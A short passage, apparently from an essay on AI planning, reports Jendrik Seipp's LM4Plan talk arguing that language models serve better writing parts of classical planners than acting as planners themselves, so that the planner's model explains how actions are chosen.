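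The distinction between plan and agent may also matter less if language models choose fewer plans themselves. In an invited talk at LM4Plan, Jendrik Seipp, a co-author of the planner comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, argued that using language models as planners is still rarely the best choice. He prefers having them write parts of a planner, which is faster and cheaper and can preserve guarantees such as optimality. In such agents, a planner chooses the actions, so an explanation from its planning model also describes how it chose them.
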